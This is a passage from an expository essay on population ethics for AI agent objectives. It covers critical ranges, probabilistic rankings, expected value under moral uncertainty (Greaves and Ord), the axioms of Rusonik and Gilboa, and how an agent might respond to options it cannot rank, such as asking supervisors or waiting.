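Taking 3 points from someone is plainly worse on its own, but if the agent also adds a person at 4, the rule no longer ranks the result below the original. In the last row, this is true even though the three original people lose everything above the neutral level. Likewise, if adding the person at 4 also made somebody else better off by half a point, the rule would not rank the result above the original. Broome recognized this problem and called such neutrality "greedy".

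The agent can also reach a definitely worse outcome through steps that the rule does not rank. Suppose it adds the person at 4 and lowers the person at 8 to 5, as in the third row. If the reward counts whoever is alive at each step, the rule also does not rank letting the added person die against keeping them alive. If the agent lets them die, it ends with three people at 3, 6 and 5, which is worse than 3, 6 and 8. To avoid this, it has to remember the options it passed up and refuse any outcome that is worse than one of them.

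Narrowing the range reduces the size of the losses it can cancel, but the range then covers fewer of the additions that people consider neutral. At the other extreme, some theories treat populations of different sizes as never comparable. Greaves objects that, on such a theory, adding one person could not count as worse even if it turned everyone else's blissful life into a hellish one.

### Probabilities instead of gaps

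Eckersley's other version of an uncertain objective gives the probability that one population is better than another. It also has a minimum amount of uncertainty. Every complete ranking breaks at least one link of the four-step cycle, so the probabilities of breaking each link add up to at least 100%, and at least one of them must be 25% or more. For a cycle of n steps, that 25% becomes 1/n.

Suppose an agent gives a 25% probability to each of four rankings of populations A, B, C and D. Each ranking rejects a different one of four claims: that B is better than A, C better than B, D better than C, and A better than D. Each claim then has a 75% chance of being right. If the agent compares two populations at a time and always moves to the one more likely to be better, it goes from A to B, C, D and back to A, adding 990 people on the way and removing them at the end. If it compares all four at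 once, each has a 25% chance of being best. Eckersley suggests that an agent should act only if its leading option beats the next by some margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. Here the four options are tied, so the agent would ask for supervision.

These probabilities don't measure how much is at stake. *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* (Greaves and Ord, 2017) examines a method that takes the stakes into account. The agent multiplies the value each theory assigns to an outcome by its confidence in that theory, then adds the results to get the outcome's expected value. This requires the theories to measure value on a common scale.

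In one example, a population of 4 people has an average welfare of 50, and a population of 16 has an average of 25. The larger population scores 200 higher under the total rule (400 against 200) and 25 lower under the average rule. If a designer has equal confidence in both rules and gives each a weight of one half, the larger population scores higher overall by 100 − 12.5 = 87.5. But nothing in the average rule fixes its unit, so the designer could multiply all its values by the same number, and any number above 8 would make the smaller population score higher overall.

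One way to choose the factor is to match the theories' units in a case where they agree. For example, both rules could assign the same value to raising one person's welfare by one point in a fixed group, which means multiplying the average rule's values by the size of the group. The larger population scores higher if the group has 4 people, making the factor 4, but the smaller one does if the group has 16. Another way is to give every theory the same spread of values over some set of options, but the result depends on which options the designer includes.

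Greaves and Ord show that once the scale is fixed, the total rule takes over in large populations even if the agent has little confidence in it. Suppose N people have welfare 6 and the agent can add one person at 4. The total rule values this at +4 whatever N is. The average rule values it at −2/(N + 1), which shrinks toward zero. If the agent has 1% confidence in the total rule and 99% in the average rule, and multiplies the average rule's values by s, the expected change is

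0.01 × 4 − 0.99 × 2s/(N + 1).

The expected change is positive once N + 1 exceeds 49.5s. With s = 1, a population of 49 is enough, and with s at a million, it takes about 50 million people. But if the designer rematches the units at each population size, so that s = N + 1, the expected change is −1.94 at every population size. Greaves and Ord therefore require the scale to stay fixed as the population changes.

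They expect the effect to matter in practice. Suppose the present generation could give up 0.1% of its lifetime welfare to lower the risk of imminent extinction by one in 100,000. They assume humanity would otherwise last another million years, with seven billion people per century. The total rule then favours the sacrifice 99 times as strongly as a theory that counts only existing people opposes it. If the two theories share a unit for the welfare of existing people, the agent should make the sacrifice even if it is only about 1% as confident in the total rule as in its rival. If the theories are instead scaled by the spread of their values, the outcome is unclear.

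If the agent also gives some weight to critical-level rules, the rule that prevails is a critical-level rule whose level is the average of the candidate levels, weighted by confidence. With 40% confidence in a level of 0 and 10% in a level of 5, the agent acts as though it had 50% confidence in a level of 1. Taking the expected value thus turns uncertainty about the zero point into a definite zero point. This avoids swallowed losses. With equal confidence in levels of 0 and 5, the combined level is 2.5, so adding a person at 4 while taking 3 points from someone else changes the score by 1.5 − 3 = −1.5, and the agent declines. However, the agent would act as if it were certain of 2.5, and would have no reason to ask anyone about it.

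Greaves and Ord accept that some readers will take their result as a reason to reject expected value. Under expected value, even tiny confidence in the total rule or a critical-level rule implies something close to the repugnant conclusion, with lives barely above the averaged critical level. They compare this to handing your wallet to a stranger because there is a minute chance that he will keep his promise of an astronomical reward. They see the extinction case as more like buying insurance, since they think nobody should have less than about 1% confidence in the total rule. Their analysis leaves out theories with incomparable outcomes, so it does not cover how to combine probabilities with a critical range.

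### Axioms that fix a single threshold

Rusonik and Gilboa (2025), in *Population Ethics*, show how a definite zero can come from a planner's own rankings. They describe a population by how many people occupy each "position", such as an income level or a kind of life. The planner's ranking has to satisfy three axioms:

- *Weak order.* The planner can compare any two populations, and the comparisons are transitive.
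- *Union.* If population I is at least as good as J, it remains so when the planner adds the same third population to both, and the reverse also holds.
- *Archimedean axiom.* If K is better than L, then enough copies of K, added to any population, make it better than any other population with equally many copies of L added.

A planner whose ranking satisfies these axioms must rank populations by adding up the utilities of each person's position. These utilities are unique except for their unit, so the planner cannot choose a different zero point.

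Adding a constant to every utility makes no difference when comparing single outcomes, but it can when comparing the total utility of groups of different sizes. Suppose a planner finds two people in comfort exactly as good as three people in modest circumstances. Utilities of 3 for comfort and 2 for modest circumstances fit this judgement, because both groups total 6. Adding 1 to each utility makes the totals 8 and 9, which no longer fit. The planner can find the sign of a position's utility by asking whether a society would be better or worse with one more person in that position.

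However, the derived zero is a critical level, which need not be the neutral level. Rusonik and Gilboa interpret it as the point at which the planner believes people are indifferent between existing and not existing. But a planner who thinks lives are worth living above 0 and subtracts 5 for every person also satisfies all three axioms. The theorem would then put the zero at 5, which identifies this planner's threshold but doesn't show that the threshold is correct.

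The axioms also leave open whether the threshold applies to each year or to a whole life, because a position can describe either a single period or a lifespan.

The union axiom rules out averaging. One person at 6 has a higher average than ten people at 5, but adding ten people at 0 to each population reverses the order, with averages of about 0.55 and 2.5. The Archimedean axiom rules out absolute priorities. Rusonik and Gilboa point out that, under this axiom, giving enough people an extra $100 a month can make up for someone's death. They find the axiom more acceptable when extreme outcomes are excluded. They do not present their theorem as an argument for utilitarianism.

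A critical range violates the first axiom because it leaves some populations unranked. Rusonik and Gilboa defend complete rankings by arguing that "decisions have to be taken", and that politicians will make any choice the model leaves open. They add that one could start from a partial ranking and study all the ways to complete it. A critical range gives such a partial ranking, made up of the comparisons on which all planners with thresholds in the range would agree. Their theorem applies to a planner who has already made up their mind about every population, so it doesn't refute Eckersley's objection that nobody is yet entitled to such confidence.

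### When the objective ranks neither option

An agent that cannot rank some of its options still has to act. Eckersley lists several possible responses but considers none of them ideal. They include asking a human, doing nothing, choosing at random, treating the options as equally good, and searching for a clearly better one. Greaves and Ord note that doing nothing is also an action in the relevant sense.

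In an example with invented numbers, an agent runs a health service with 100 couples who need fertility treatment and 100 patients who will die without an operation. Both treatments always work, and everyone concerned would have welfare 4 per year. If the critical range is 0 to 5 per year, the agent cannot rank either treatment against leaving people untreated. If it waits a year, 20 couples become unable to conceive and 70 patients die.

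| Response | Births | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 |
| Wait a year, then treat everyone who is left | 80 | 70 |
| Choose at random | about 50 | about 50 |
| Treat the options as equal and take the cheaper | 0 | 100 |
| Ask, and get an immediate yes | 100 | 0 |

Doing nothing has the same effect here as a definite critical level of 5, but this result depends on what the programmer defined as the default. If the agent had taken over a service that was already treating people, and doing nothing meant leaving it running, the result would be 100 births and no deaths.

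If the designer applies the range to whole lives instead of years, deaths no longer cause this problem. As with a single lifetime critical level, a death then doesn't change the number of people counted, so an operation that gives a patient ten more years at welfare level 4 is better than no operation. The value of a birth can still be uncertain. For example, a child who would live forty years at level 4 has a lifetime total of 160, which falls inside a lifetime range from 0 to 200.

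Asking a human works best for rare and important choices. An agent that allocates medical care would constantly face unranked options, since many of its decisions affect how many children people have. Supervisors who see two options at a time may also lead the agent around the cycle, approving each step from A to D and then the return to A. Showing them all four populations together would at least reveal the conflict. If the designer trains a utility function on the supervisors' answers, the function will rank every pair of options, and the agent will stop asking.

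Waiting makes sense when it keeps both options available. If supervisors do have to rule on the operations, the agent can keep the patients alive in the meantime, because a later ruling in their favour would be useless if they had died. It has no equally safe way to wait on the fertility treatments, because a child may be born before supervisors rule against treatment, or a couple may lose the ability to conceive before supervisors approve it.
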